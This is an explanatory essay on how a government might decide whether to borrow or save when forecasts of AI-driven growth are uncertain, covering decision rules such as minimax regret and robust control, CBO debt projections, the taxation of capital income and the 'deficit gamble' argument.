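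A ministry can also use what little it knows about the odds. Anderson and Zachary suggest letting planners state that some scenarios are less likely than others, without giving exact probabilities, and then guarding against the worst odds that remain possible. If the advisers agree only that stagnation is at most half as likely as the baseline, the lowest expected payoff is 3.3 for holding steady, 2.7 for saving and −0.7 for borrowing. The cautious choice therefore shifts from saving to holding steady, without anyone having to give odds for the surge.

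### Regret and the list of options

Regret depends on what else the ministry could have done, so adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose an official proposes a fourth policy, "borrow heavily", which pays −20, 0 and 18. It is the worst of the four by this standard, with a regret of 22 in a stagnation. But it raises the best available payoff in a surge from 10 to 18, so the largest regrets of the original policies become 10 for borrowing, 12 for holding steady and 15 for saving. Adding an option that the ministry rejects has therefore led it to choose "borrow now".

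Anderson and Zachary prove that a suitable extra option can do this for any policy that is strictly the best on at least one path. All three policies in the table qualify, so an official who controlled the list could produce whichever result they wanted. Planners do use this method. In 2022 Anderson and Zachary described how Britain's National Grid used "least worst regret" each year to help decide which electricity network projects to start. Private firms have money at stake in such decisions.

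Defenders of minimax regret answer that the menu of options should affect the choice. If a government really could have had 18 in a surge, settling for 6 is a bigger mistake than it looked before. The economist Jörg Stoye drew up a set of axioms, or basic requirements for choice, that only minimax regret satisfies. They include a weaker form of independence: if a new option doesn't beat the best existing option on any path, adding it can't change the decision unless the decision-maker chooses it. This defence is reasonable when the options are real, but it doesn't protect against invented ones, so someone with no stake in the outcome should check that each policy on the list could be carried out.

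A government can often reduce its regret further by mixing policies. Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket, since a mixture limits the damage from each of two opposite errors. If payoffs combine in proportion to each policy's share, a programme that is one-sixth "borrow now" and five-sixths "hold steady" has payoffs of −1.3, 4.7 and 6.7. Its largest regret is 3.3, compared with 4 for holding steady alone.

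The mixture also shows that only a few scenarios may determine the choice. Its regret is 3.3 in both stagnation and surge but only 0.3 on the baseline, so modest changes to the baseline payoffs would make no difference. Anderson and Zachary prove more generally that when a planner chooses n quantities, and costs change smoothly enough with them, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice. If a ministry uses this standard to choose one quantity, such as how much to borrow, two extreme scenarios may determine its decision, however many its report includes.

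### Expected value without agreed odds

Expected value avoids these problems, but only for people who accept the odds. The economist Christopher Sims thinks policymakers should state their odds anyway. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), he argues that minimax methods violate the sure-thing principle, which says that anyone who would choose the same policy whether they knew an event would happen or knew it would not should also choose it before finding out. People who break this rule can accept a series of bets that is guaranteed to lose them money.

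Sims also points out that procedures which avoid probabilities may imply probabilities that nobody would defend. In the ministry's table, for example, saving has the highest expected value only if the probability of stagnation is above 50%. A minister who chose saving by maximin might be surprised to learn this and reconsider. Checking the implied odds doesn't always work, as Anderson and Zachary show with a case in which no odds would justify the minimax choice.

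Barlevy replies that the sure-thing principle is a matter of taste. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, people prefer a lottery with known odds to one with unknown odds, in a pattern that no fixed set of beliefs can explain. Later experiments found the same behaviour. Some people stick to their choice after learning that it breaks the axioms, and Barlevy sees no objective ground for overruling them. This supports a person's right to be cautious, but it doesn't show that a government should be cautious on behalf of citizens who may feel differently.

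The dispute over the odds also matters less than it appears to. If stagnation has a 20% chance, holding steady has the highest expected value unless the chance of a surge exceeds 53%, so it remains the best choice whether that chance is 3% or 20%. A ministry can calculate such thresholds before asking advisers for probabilities. The advisers then need only say whether they think the chance of a surge is above or below 53%.

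### When the effect of a policy is uncertain

So far the payoffs have been known and only the growth path has been uncertain. A government may also be unsure how well its own tools work. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) found a reason to use a tool less when its effect is uncertain.

Suppose a central bank wants to raise output by an amount y. It applies x units of stimulus, and each unit raises output by ā on average, with a variance of σ². The bank wants to keep the expected squared miss as small as possible:

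expected squared miss = (y − āx)² + σ²x²

The first term is the average shortfall, which shrinks as the bank approaches full stimulus. The second is the unpredictability that the stimulus itself creates, which grows with every unit. The best balance is

x = āy / (ā² + σ²)

If a central bank wants to raise output by 2% and each unit of stimulus adds 1% on average, it would use 2 units if it were sure of the effect. If the effect of each unit has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the bank should use only 1.6 units. Output then falls short of the target on average, but the expected squared miss is 0.8, compared with 1.0 for 2 units.

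Brainard's result supports caution only when the tool's effect is uncertain, though people often take it as a general argument for caution. Doubt about other influences on output, such as next year's productivity growth, leaves x the same, because using less stimulus doesn't reduce that risk. Not knowing the growth rate may be a reason for precautionary saving, but it isn't by itself a reason to respond less strongly to a recession. It becomes one if rapid technological change also makes the effects of policy harder to predict.

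Barlevy reviews several cases in which uncertainty calls for a stronger response. In one, a central bank doesn't know how long shocks last. Because long-lasting shocks do more damage than brief ones, the bank should respond as if they will last somewhat longer than its middle estimate. In another, the bank has targets for both inflation and output. If it fears that lowering inflation could greatly reduce output, it should protect output more firmly and let inflation move further from its target.

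The response can also be stronger when the doubt is lopsided. Suppose the bank knows only that each unit of stimulus adds between 0.2% and 1.2% to output. Under maximin, it should act as if the effect were 0.7%, the middle of the range. If its usual estimate was 1%, it will apply about 40% more stimulus than usual. But if the lower end of the range falls even slightly below zero, so that stimulus might reduce output, the bank should do nothing under maximin. Barlevy admits that it is somewhat backwards for a tiny gain in the worst case to determine such an abrupt change in policy.

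### Robust control

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a less abrupt form of caution from engineers' methods for controlling machines they can't model exactly. The policymaker starts with a trusted model and imagines an opponent who sees the policy and then replaces that model with a more damaging one. The opponent faces a penalty that rises with the replacement's distance from the trusted model. The policymaker chooses the policy that does best against this opponent.

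In the ministry's example, the trusted model is a set of odds p over the three paths, and the opponent replaces it with other odds q. A policy with payoff u on each path is then worth

value = minimum over q of [ Σ q·u + θ × Σ q·ln(q/p) ]

The second sum, relative entropy, measures how far q has moved from p, and θ sets how heavily the calculation penalizes that distance. A high θ means that the ministry trusts its model. The next table starts from the optimistic adviser's odds of 10%, 20% and 70%.

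| Penalty θ | Borrow now | Hold steady | Save now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (full trust) | 6.8 | 5.2 | 2.9 | Borrow now |
| 20 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 2.9 | Borrow now |
| 5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 2.9 | Hold steady |
| 1 | −5.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 | Save now |

Full trust gives the same answer as expected value, and the answer approaches maximin as θ approaches zero. The opponent also chooses different odds for each policy. At θ = 5, it raises the probability of stagnation from 10% to 71% if the ministry borrows, but only to 12% if the ministry saves, because the ministry then has little to lose from stagnation.

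The ministry therefore needs a defensible way to set θ. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, propose using the probability of mistaking one model for another after looking at the data. The ministry would then guard against models that past data can't easily rule out and ignore the rest. Some limit is essential because, as Hansen and Marinacci (2016) concede in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, there may be little of value left to say about the decision if the set of possible errors is too large.

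In *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, Hansen and Sargent (2020) use this method to model an investor who fears that slow growth will last and that fast growth won't. A finance ministry with the same fears would plan as if a bad decade might be permanent and a good one temporary. It might be able to do this by making its forecasts suitably pessimistic and then choosing policies in the usual way. *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, also by Hansen and Sargent, shows that this works for a common class of models, those with linear equations and squared losses, because fear of a wrong model changes only the forecasts.

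Sims's main complaint is that economists who applied robust control to monetary policy studied small errors and took the large questions for granted. They allowed for mistakes in a model's coefficients, for example, but ignored the possibility that interest rates would hit zero and leave the central bank unable to stop a fall in prices. Barlevy notes that even critics find the calculations useful for showing where a policy might go wrong.

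The complaint is serious for a government worried about AI. An economy in which machines do the research is very different from a model fitted to the past century, so a penalty that keeps the opponent close to that model will rule such an economy out. The ministry has to include the surge as a separate model. Hansen and Sargent (2023) allow for this in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* by separating doubt about the odds of different models from doubt about whether each model is right. A ministry could then be very unsure how likely a surge is, while allowing for smaller errors in its account of what a surge would do.

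## Tracing how growth reaches the government budget

The payoffs in the ministry's table were invented. To replace them with real ones, its officials would have to estimate how each growth path affects the public finances. A richer country pays more tax, which makes its debt easier to carry, but in the most detailed US estimates this extra tax accounts for very little of the improvement. Most of it comes from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, so the size of the gain depends heavily on whether Congress lets spending shrink relative to the economy.

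### The debt formula

One equation links growth to the debt ratio:

debt ratio this year = debt ratio last year × (1 + r)/(1 + g) + primary deficit

Here r is the average interest rate on government debt and g is the growth rate of GDP (either both include inflation or neither does). The primary deficit is government spending other than interest, minus revenue, as a percentage of GDP. Interest adds to existing debt, while growth raises the GDP against which that debt is measured.

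Some round numbers close to the US position in 2026 are a debt ratio of 99%, an interest rate of 3.5%, growth of 4% including inflation, and a primary deficit of 2.5% of GDP. A year later the ratio is

99 × 1.035/1.04 + 2.5 = 98.5 + 2.5 = 101.0

If growth were 5% instead, the ratio would be 100.1, so an extra percentage point of growth lowers it by about 0.9 points in the first year. Because r is slightly below g in this example, a primary deficit of about 0.5% of GDP, a fifth of the assumed deficit, would hold the ratio steady.

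CBO's baseline, its projection under current law, has federal debt rising from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 108% in 2030, 129% in 2040 and 175% in 2056, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*. CBO finished these projections before the Supreme Court ruled many of the new tariffs illegal, so they include revenue that the government may not get. Over the same 30 years, spending grows from 23.3% to 27.9% of GDP and revenue only from 17.5% to 18.8%, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Auerbach and Gale attribute the rise in debt to persistent primary deficits and growing interest on existing debt.

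### Revenue and spending

Revenue grows slightly faster than GDP because Congress ties income tax brackets to prices or leaves them fixed, so people move into higher brackets as their real pay rises. This effect is tiny. Dynan and colleagues cite a CBO estimate that an extra 0.5 percentage points of TFP growth a year would raise revenue by only 0.14% of GDP after three decades.

Spending responds less than revenue. Social Security bases a new pensioner's first payment on wages, but later increases follow prices. CBO expects Medicare, the health programme for older people, to spend more per patient as GDP per head rises, though it leaves that spending unchanged for the first ten years of its growth scenarios. Spending on Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, lags growth a little more because growth lifts some of them above the income limit. CBO assumes that food aid and veterans' benefits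 don't respond to growth at all. The rest is discretionary spending, which Congress votes on each year and which includes defence, research and transport. In the baseline, CBO raises it with inflation for ten years, then gradually shifts to raising it with GDP.

Over 30 years, these rules greatly affect spending as a share of GDP. A programme that costs 6% of GDP today and rises only with prices would cost 4.5% of GDP after 30 years on the stagnation path, 3.5% on the baseline, 2.6% in a boom and 1.4% in a surge, although it would buy the same amount in each case.

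### Old debt and interest rates

When GDP grows, a government's existing debt shrinks relative to GDP because the dollar amount owed stays the same. But faster growth tends to raise interest rates, and the government pays those higher rates on new borrowing, including what it borrows to replace maturing bonds.

The next table applies the debt formula to a country that starts with debt of 101% of GDP and runs a primary deficit of 2.5% of GDP every year. On the baseline path, it pays 1.5% interest after inflation. The columns differ only in how far interest rates move when growth departs from the baseline.

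| Growth path | Debt after 30 years if rates don't move | If rates move 1 point per point of growth | If rates move 1.5 points per point of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 198% | 164% | 150% |
| Baseline | 164% | 164% | 164% |
| Boom | 132% | 164% | 184% |
| Surge | 84% | 165% | 236% |

If interest rates don't respond to growth, a surge almost halves the debt ratio compared with the baseline. If they move point for point with growth, the benefit disappears, because r − g stays the same. If they move more than that, fast growth raises the debt ratio above the baseline. The last two columns correspond to θ = 1 and θ = 1.5 in the interest-rate formula that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used.

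The table exaggerates the speed of the change because it applies the new rate to the whole debt at once. In practice, a treasury pays the old rates until its bonds mature. A country whose growth speeds up therefore gains for some years before its interest costs catch up, while one whose growth slows down keeps paying the higher rates set when growth was faster.

### How half a point of growth removes 39 points of debt

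Dynan and colleagues combined all these effects by applying the percentage changes in CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* (2025) to the 2026 baseline. If annual TFP growth is 0.5 percentage points higher, debt reaches 136% of GDP after 30 years instead of 175%. Even the lower figure is well above today's ratio.

Of those 39 points, 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP, 7 from old debt (after allowing for the higher interest on it), and 2 from revenue. CBO expects interest rates to rise by about as much as TFP growth, which is close to the middle column of the table and helps explain why old debt contributes so little. If rates didn't rise at all, the debt ratio would be another 12 points lower. Rates could also rise more than CBO expects, for example if companies keep borrowing to build data centres and power plants.

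Dynan and colleagues are more cautious than CBO about discretionary spending. CBO's growth scenarios keep it at the same dollar amounts however large the economy becomes, which would shrink it from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.0% in 2056. Dynan and colleagues assume it grows with GDP after roughly the first decade, so it falls only to 4.5%.

Their other scenarios change who receives the extra income and how many people have jobs:

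| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Extra GDP after 30 years | Debt ratio after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion | 16% | 136% |
| Unequal growth | 0.5 points | Top fifth, through work and capital | 16% | 126% |
| Unequal growth with job losses | 0.5 points | Top fifth, through work and capital | 16% | about 126% |
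| Growth that favours capital | 1.0 points | Top fifth, through capital only | 35% | 126% |
| Variant of the previous row | 1.0 points | Top fifth, through work and capital | 35% | 81% |

Greater inequality improves the budget in these estimates. The average household pays 20.6% of its income in federal taxes, while the top fifth pays 25.9%, so the government collects more when the extra income goes to the top. It also spends more on Medicaid than if poorer households had shared in the growth, but the extra tax revenue is larger.

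The job losses seem to cost nothing only because the researchers assume that the remaining workers make up for the lost labour, perhaps through longer hours or better skills, and don't estimate the extra benefits that jobless people would claim. If output fell along with employment, the debt ratio would improve by less.

### Why income from capital brings in less tax

The last two rows have the same growth, and the extra income goes to the same fifth of the population, but the debt ratios are 45 points apart because the United States taxes capital more lightly than work. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) explains that the top federal income tax rate on pay is 37%, compared with 21% for corporate profits and 23.8% for long-term capital gains, and that much capital sits in tax-protected retirement accounts and charitable endowments.

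Dynan and colleagues work out an average rate in steps. A new investment that earns only a normal return faces a tax rate of about 10%, because the rules are generous to equipment. Returns on existing assets and unusually high profits face corporate tax at 21% and then capital gains tax, which they put at an effective 9% because owners can delay selling or leave assets to their heirs. The combined rate is

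1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) = 28%

They assume that half the new capital income is of each kind, which gives an average rate of 19%, and then subtract 4 points for tax evasion. The resulting 15% rate is 42% lower than the 25.9% that the top fifth pays on average.

A rough calculation shows how much the tax rate on the extra income matters. When GDP is 35% larger than it otherwise would be, the extra income makes up about 26% of the total. Taxing it at 15% instead of 25.9% costs the government about 2.8% of GDP in the final year. The loss starts near zero, so it averages about 1.4% of GDP a year and adds about 42 points of debt over 30 years, close to the researchers' 45. By the same arithmetic, leaving out the allowance for evasion would lower the debt ratio by about 16 points, so these results depend heavily on tax rates that nobody knows precisely.

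John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale University looked at the same problem over a shorter period in July 2026. In their rapid-growth scenario, GDP grows by 3.3% a year and workers' share of income falls. This raises federal revenue in 2030 by $216 billion, about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit CBO projects for that year. With slower AI-driven growth, revenue hardly changes. The gain from rapid growth could be roughly halved if AI replaces workers and moves income towards capital, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?* These figures are based on the present tax system, which Congress might well change if capital income rose this much.

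### The part of the gain that Congress may spend

Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". The 30 points from slower spending would appear only if Congress let public services and many benefits shrink relative to the rest of the economy for three decades, which it has rarely done. Non-defence discretionary spending and benefits outside Social Security and the main health programmes have shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, and defence spending has shown none for three. Revenue has shown no trend either, which suggests that Congress eventually cuts taxes when rising incomes push people into higher brackets.

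There are good reasons for government spending to keep up with economic growth. As pay rises across the economy, teachers, nurses and soldiers could earn more elsewhere, so the government has to raise their pay just to provide the same service. A richer public may also want better roads and more research. If retirement benefits didn't keep up, retired people's incomes would fall further behind those of workers, and some voters would see that as a broken promise.

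If all spending kept pace with GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain. That is an extreme case, because existing pensions rise only with prices unless Congress changes the law. Still, most of the gain is better understood as money that a future Congress could use to reduce debt, improve services or cut taxes. Congress can't use the same dollar for all three, and the standard projection assumes the money goes to debt reduction.

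### Why other estimates differ

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, look only ten years ahead but consider a much larger effect. In their model, a once-in-a-generation productivity boom cuts the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. They then consider five ways an AI boom could differ from earlier ones. Better medicine could lengthen lives and so raise spending on pensions and Medicare. Income could shift from work to capital, and displaced workers could need support. Interest rates could rise, and rivalry over AI could increase defence spending. Together these could offset more than half of the reduction, leaving the deficit above 4% of GDP.

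The Budget Lab's May 2026 study is less optimistic than one of these and more optimistic than the other. Drawing on the survey by Karger and colleagues, it assumes that productivity grows by 2.5% a year instead of the 1.8% of the past decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that if displaced workers soon find other jobs, debt in 2035 is 100.3% of GDP instead of 118%. If many people leave the workforce and the government pays each displaced worker $5,500 a year, roughly what it now spends per unemployed person, debt reaches 108%. With payments of about $42,400, the average cost of supporting a retired person, it reaches 112%.

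The figures suggest that withholding support from displaced workers would do little to reduce the debt. Raising the payment by $36,900 adds only 4 points to the debt ratio, so if the cost is proportional, the first $5,500 adds about 0.6, and debt would be around 107% even without any support. Most of the damage comes from having fewer people at work, which withholding support wouldn't fix. Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America’s $39 trillion debt crisis*, instead took these results to mean that growth can reverse the rise in debt only if the government abandons displaced workers.

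Several of these results fit a simple rule. Federal revenue is about 17.5% of GDP, so each 1% of extra GDP should bring in revenue worth a little under 0.2% of GDP. Third Way, another think tank, assumes that AI makes the economy only 1.9% larger by 2035 and finds that the deficit shrinks by 0.3% of GDP, about what the rule implies. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, assumes an extra percentage point of productivity growth every year, as in the boom of 1995–2005. By 2036 this raises revenue by $834 billion a year, or 1.8% of GDP, which also fits the rule. The two estimates differ sixfold almost entirely because they assume different amounts of growth. Harris and colleagues likewise find that the growth rate affects the deficit far more than any of their other assumptions.

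The remaining differences come mostly from what each study counts. The Budget Lab's July figure and Reason's figure cover only revenue, while Harris and colleagues also count spending and interest. Dynan and colleagues cover 30 years, which gives slow-growing spending more time to fall behind GDP than the ten years in the Budget Lab's May study. The Budget Lab's model also adjusts spending when growth changes and raises interest rates when growth or debt rises. A study that reports one year's deficit will give a smaller number than one that reports debt accumulated over decades.

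### When costs grow faster than revenue

Faster growth could even enlarge the deficit. In Reason's calculation, an extra percentage point of productivity growth brings in 1.8% of GDP in revenue by 2036. If interest rates also rise by a point, a government with debt of 120% of GDP will eventually pay another 1.2% of GDP in interest. Extra health and pension spending of 0.6% of GDP would then use up the rest of the gain. That is a small increase for programmes whose combined cost, according to AEI, already grows from 11.9% to 15.5% of GDP in CBO's baseline. Health costs have usually risen faster than GDP, and Dynan and colleagues note that past increases in these costs tended to lead to larger public subsidies.

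The debt ratio might still fall for a while, because GDP would be larger. It would end up higher than under slower growth only if interest rates rose by more than the growth rate, or spending rose by more than GDP. CBO's central estimates include neither, so a modest improvement is more likely. A ministry should still test for a higher ratio, since interest rates have already moved further than CBO expected.

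In September 2026, the ten-year Treasury rate was 5.2%, compared with the 4.1% average that CBO had assumed for the year. Senator Jeff Merkley, the leading Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, asked CBO to calculate the effect of a lasting rise. If rates gradually climb to one percentage point above the baseline, debt reaches 222% of GDP in 2056, according to the committee's *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026). That increase of 47 points is larger than the 39-point gain from faster TFP growth. Over the next ten years, rates between 0.5 and 1.5 points above the baseline would raise debt to between 124% and 133% of GDP instead of 120%, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026).

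The effect on the budget depends heavily on why interest rates are higher. If investors want higher returns because they expect rapid growth, extra output should offset some of the government's added interest cost. Merkley instead blames inflation caused by tariffs and the war in Iran, in which case the government pays more without any gain in productivity.

### If growth is slow

CBO has also estimated the effect of TFP growing 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly than in its baseline. In the 2024 edition of its scenarios, debt reaches 211% of GDP after 30 years instead of 166%, the American Action Forum reports. The economy is about 14% smaller than in the baseline, and income per person is $17,400 lower. In the 2023 edition, *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios*, slower growth raised the debt ratio from a baseline of 181% to 228%, and faster growth lowered it to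 137%. Slower growth added about 45 points in both editions. Adding the same amount to the 2026 baseline would take debt to roughly 220% of GDP in 2056.

All the effects described above then reverse. Revenue falls almost in proportion to GDP, while pensions already being paid still rise with prices and the armed forces still need paying. More families have incomes low enough to qualify for Medicaid. In dollars, the debt is only about 9% larger than in the 2024 baseline, but the economy supporting it is smaller. CBO expects interest rates to fall by about 0.5 percentage points, which gives some relief.

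The historical pattern that makes the gains from fast growth doubtful also applies to slow growth. Non-defence discretionary spending has roughly kept pace with GDP over six decades that included two long productivity slowdowns, so Congress must have held it back when growth was weak. If Congress did so again, some of the extra 45 points would never appear. But that would mean cutting services or benefits that people expected, and Dynan and colleagues observe that the public has little appetite for lower benefits or higher taxes even after half a century of rising incomes. Congress will probably find it easier to spend the proceeds of a boom than to make cuts during stagnation. If so, the budget would gain less from fast growth than it would lose from a growth shortfall of the same size.

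CBO's slow-growth case is also milder than the stagnation path, with growth of 1.3% a year (0.5 points below the 1.8% baseline) rather than 1.0%. If the extra debt rose in proportion to the growth shortfall, debt would be close to 250% of GDP after 30 years. Even that figure depends on interest rates falling as growth slows. In the simple table above, stagnation leaves debt at 164% of GDP if rates fall point for point with growth, and at 198% if they don't change.

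## Deciding whether to borrow or save on the strength of a forecast

Economists disagree about whether a forecast of fast growth should change this year's deficit. Some would borrow more, because the people who inherit the debt are expected to be richer than today's taxpayers. Others would borrow less, because the government will need a reserve if the forecast is wrong. The same economic theory can support either conclusion, depending on how uncertain the forecast is and the interest rate the government pays.

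### A two-period example

A medical student who expects a good salary will often borrow to live a little better now. Economists call this consumption smoothing and apply the same idea to generations. On the baseline path, US GDP in 30 years will be 1.71 times today's level, so a government that raises taxes now to spare future taxpayers is taking from poorer people to give to richer ones.

A simple example shows how far this argument goes. A country has an income of 100 now and an income of Y later. It can borrow an amount b and repay it later without interest. Welfare in each period is the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and an extra unit is worth less to people who already have a lot. The country does best when an extra unit of consumption is worth as much now as it will be worth, on average, later:

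1/(100 + b) = average of 1/(Y − b)

| Later income (equal odds) | Average | Best choice | Consumption now | Consumption later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 for certain | 150 | Borrow 25 | 125 | 125 |
| 100 or 200 | 150 | Borrow about 16 | 116 | 84 or 184 |
| 40 or 260 | 150 | Save about 12 | 88 | 52 or 272 |

The average forecast is 150 in every case, but the best policy ranges from borrowing a quarter of current income to saving an eighth of it. Someone living on 40 values an extra unit 6.5 times as much as someone living on 260, so the bad outcome counts for far more than the good one. Economists call saving for this reason precautionary saving. In this example, the country switches from borrowing to saving when later income could be as low as about 63 or as high as about 237.

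None of the four growth paths is as bad as an income of 40. Even under stagnation, GDP grows by 35% over 30 years, so a planner who looked only at total income would still borrow something. A government's budget is more exposed than total income because most of its revenue is already committed. The US government collects 17.5% of GDP and spends about 12% of GDP on pensions and the main health programmes. If revenue falls 10% short and those programmes continue as planned, the amount left for everything else shrinks by almost a third.

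### Why the theory of optimal saving gives no clear answer

Interest can remove the case for borrowing even if growth is certain. Suppose the country in the example is sure its later income will be 150, but it pays 50% interest between the two periods, so its debt grows as fast as its income. With logarithmic welfare, it should borrow nothing.

The answer also depends on how willing people are to accept uneven consumption over time in exchange for a larger total. This willingness is called the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, and it is 1 for logarithmic welfare. If it is one half, people care more about smoothing consumption, and the country should borrow 10. If it is 2, they care more about the high return, and the country should save 20. Estimates vary widely and include both cases.

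Dynan and colleagues asked whether faster growth from AI would justify larger deficits. They found that a planner who weighs the welfare of every generation might want the nation to save either more or less. Households and firms would also change how much they save. People who expect higher pay, or whose shares have risen, would probably spend more right away, while higher interest rates would encourage some of them to save. The federal government would have to make up the difference between what the nation should save and what households and firms do save. It would also have to know whether the nation was saving too little before AI. The researchers concluded that this kind of analysis gives policymakers no ready guidance on the deficit.

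Their analysis concerns a rise in expected growth. AI has also widened the range of serious forecasts, and the theoretical effect of that is clearer.

### Whether uncertainty is a reason to wait

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, said in 2013 that basing policy on budget forecasts more than ten years ahead was "kind of a crazy thing to do". He pointed out that the 90% range for the deficit only five years ahead already spanned 10% of GDP. The economist Paul Krugman made a similar argument in 2014, when the United States had more immediate problems than the debt it would have a generation later.

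Auerbach (2014), in *Fiscal Uncertainty and How to Deal with It*, agreed that the forecasts were poor. CBO's forecasts of the deficits for 2005 to 2014, made up to ten years ahead, missed by an average of 6.3% of potential GDP, or 2.9% after removing the effect of new laws. But unlike Summers, Auerbach argued that if the central forecast is a reason to save, doubt about it is a reason to save more. Saving is then a form of insurance, which can be worth buying even if it turns out not to have been needed.

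Auerbach also answered the argument about richer successors. Their wealth may be a reason to leave them a larger share of the bill, but it has little bearing on how the government should respond to uncertainty, unless richer people also mind risk less. Collecting the money from them is also difficult, because the damage a tax does to work and investment rises roughly with the square of its rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples the damage.

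Uncertainty raises this cost further, though perhaps by less than Auerbach suggests. In one of the paper's examples, a government expects to need a top tax rate of 60%, but its revenue needs could turn out 20% higher or lower. The rate would then be 72% or 48%, and under the rule of squares the average damage would be only 4% greater than at a steady 60%. The possibility of a debt crisis is a stronger reason for a reserve, because the losses could be much larger and nobody knows what level of debt would trigger one.

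Auerbach accepts delay when a government expects to learn more and can't easily undo its decision, as with a reorganisation of health care. Auerbach and Hassett (1999), in *Uncertainty and the Design of Long-Run Fiscal Policy*, studied when to act using a model with overlapping generations, and found that uncertainty generally made it best to act sooner. When they assumed that governments can change policy only occasionally, a government that did act had reason to save even more, since it might not get another chance for years.

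However, the same assumption gave the government a reason to leave policy alone at times, especially when it ought to tighten. If it cuts the incomes of people who are already old, no later government can compensate them. Auerbach and Hassett therefore describe the best policy as "great caution in general, but punctuated by occasional periods of apparent irresponsibility". In their follow-up, *Optimal Long-Run Fiscal Policy* (2002), they assumed that one major reform rules out another for a generation. Reforming pensions now would then use up a valuable option, so waiting may be better than acting.

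For a government unsure about AI, this is a decent argument for waiting to see whether a surge is coming before completely redesigning its pension system. It is a much weaker argument for running a larger deficit in the meantime. The information may also come late. Dynan and colleagues recall that Americans debated how to respond to competition from Chinese imports only after much of the harm had become entrenched.

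### The deficit gamble

*The Deficit Gamble*, a 1990s paper by Ball, Elmendorf and Mankiw, examined what happens if a government borrows once and never raises taxes to repay the debt. Instead, it borrows again to pay the interest and replace maturing bonds. If the economy grows faster than the debt, the debt gradually shrinks relative to GDP. The next table shows what happens when a government borrows 10% of GDP in this way, at two interest rates that stay fixed regardless of growth.

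| Growth path | Debt after 30 years at 1.5% real interest | Debt after 30 years at 3% real interest |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 11.6% of GDP | 18.0% of GDP |
| Baseline | 9.2% of GDP | 14.2% of GDP |
| Boom | 6.8% of GDP | 10.6% of GDP |
| Surge | 3.6% of GDP | 5.6% of GDP |

At 1.5% interest, the debt shrinks relative to GDP on every path except stagnation. Ball and his co-authors found that, judging by past US interest and growth rates, a government could very probably borrow this way without ever raising taxes to repay the debt. In their model, every generation can be better off if this succeeds, because the first benefits from the spending and no later one has to pay for it.

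They still did not recommend the gamble. It fails when growth is slow, so some later generation would have to pay higher taxes when it is already poorer than expected. The government would in effect be adding to people's risk from slow growth when it should be insuring them against it. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *The Deficit Gamble* (2004) quotes, the three economists suggest that an eternal optimist like Ronald Reagan might accept a bet that a realist would call imprudent.

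A government can try to limit its losses by promising to cut the deficit if debt becomes expensive. Auerbach and Yagan (2024) tested a version in which Congress cuts the deficit by 1.5% of GDP only when inflation-adjusted interest on the debt exceeds 2% of GDP. To keep the debt stable in bad cases, Congress had to be willing to do this at least twice within 11 years. US debt is now 101% of GDP and its average interest rate is about 1.5 points above inflation, so inflation-adjusted interest is roughly 1.5% of GDP. It would reach 2% if the average rate rose by another half a point.

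### Low interest rates and what has changed since

Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, made the best-known modern case for worrying less about government debt in a lecture to the American Economic Association in January 2019. Interest rates on US government debt had been lower than the growth rate for most of the country's history, as the think tank Bruegel (2019) explained in its review of the lecture. If that continued, the government could roll over its debt without ever raising taxes, so the debt would have no fiscal cost. It might still reduce welfare, because savings lent to the government can't also pay for factories, but Blanchard thought the loss was probably small.

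Blanchard favoured borrowing in two situations, according to The Fiscal Times' *The Great Debt Debate* (2019). One was a slump in which the central bank had already cut interest rates to about zero and could do little more. The other was public investment whose risk-adjusted return exceeded the government's borrowing rate. In *Public Debt and Low Interest Rates*, Blanchard (2019) said that the purpose was not to argue for more debt. Blanchard also took seriously the danger that investors might come to see the debt as risky and demand higher interest, which would itself make the debt riskier.

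Critics replied that low rates alone would not fix the US budget. Gale (2019) projected that debt would climb from 78% of GDP to 169% by 2049 even if interest rates rose but stayed below the growth rate throughout, because growth above the interest rate can offset only a small primary deficit. Gale also noted that several economists who stressed low rates, including Summers, opposed larger deficits except to fight recessions or pay for investment, so the two sides disagreed less about ordinary spending than the publicity suggested.

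Gregory Mankiw returned to the argument of *The Deficit Gamble* in an essay quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *There's No National Ponzi Scheme*. Mankiw wrote that a government that relies on rolling over its debt forever "is gambling", and that the policy "may well work, but it might not".

The odds have worsened since then. In 2019 the ten-year Treasury rate averaged about 2%, while nominal GDP grew about 4%. By September 2026 the rate was 5.2%, and the baseline path with 2% inflation implies nominal growth of only 3.8%. Even on the boom path, nominal GDP would grow 4.8%, more slowly than debt borrowed at that rate. The average rate on all federal debt is still slightly below the growth rate, but only until older bonds with lower rates mature.

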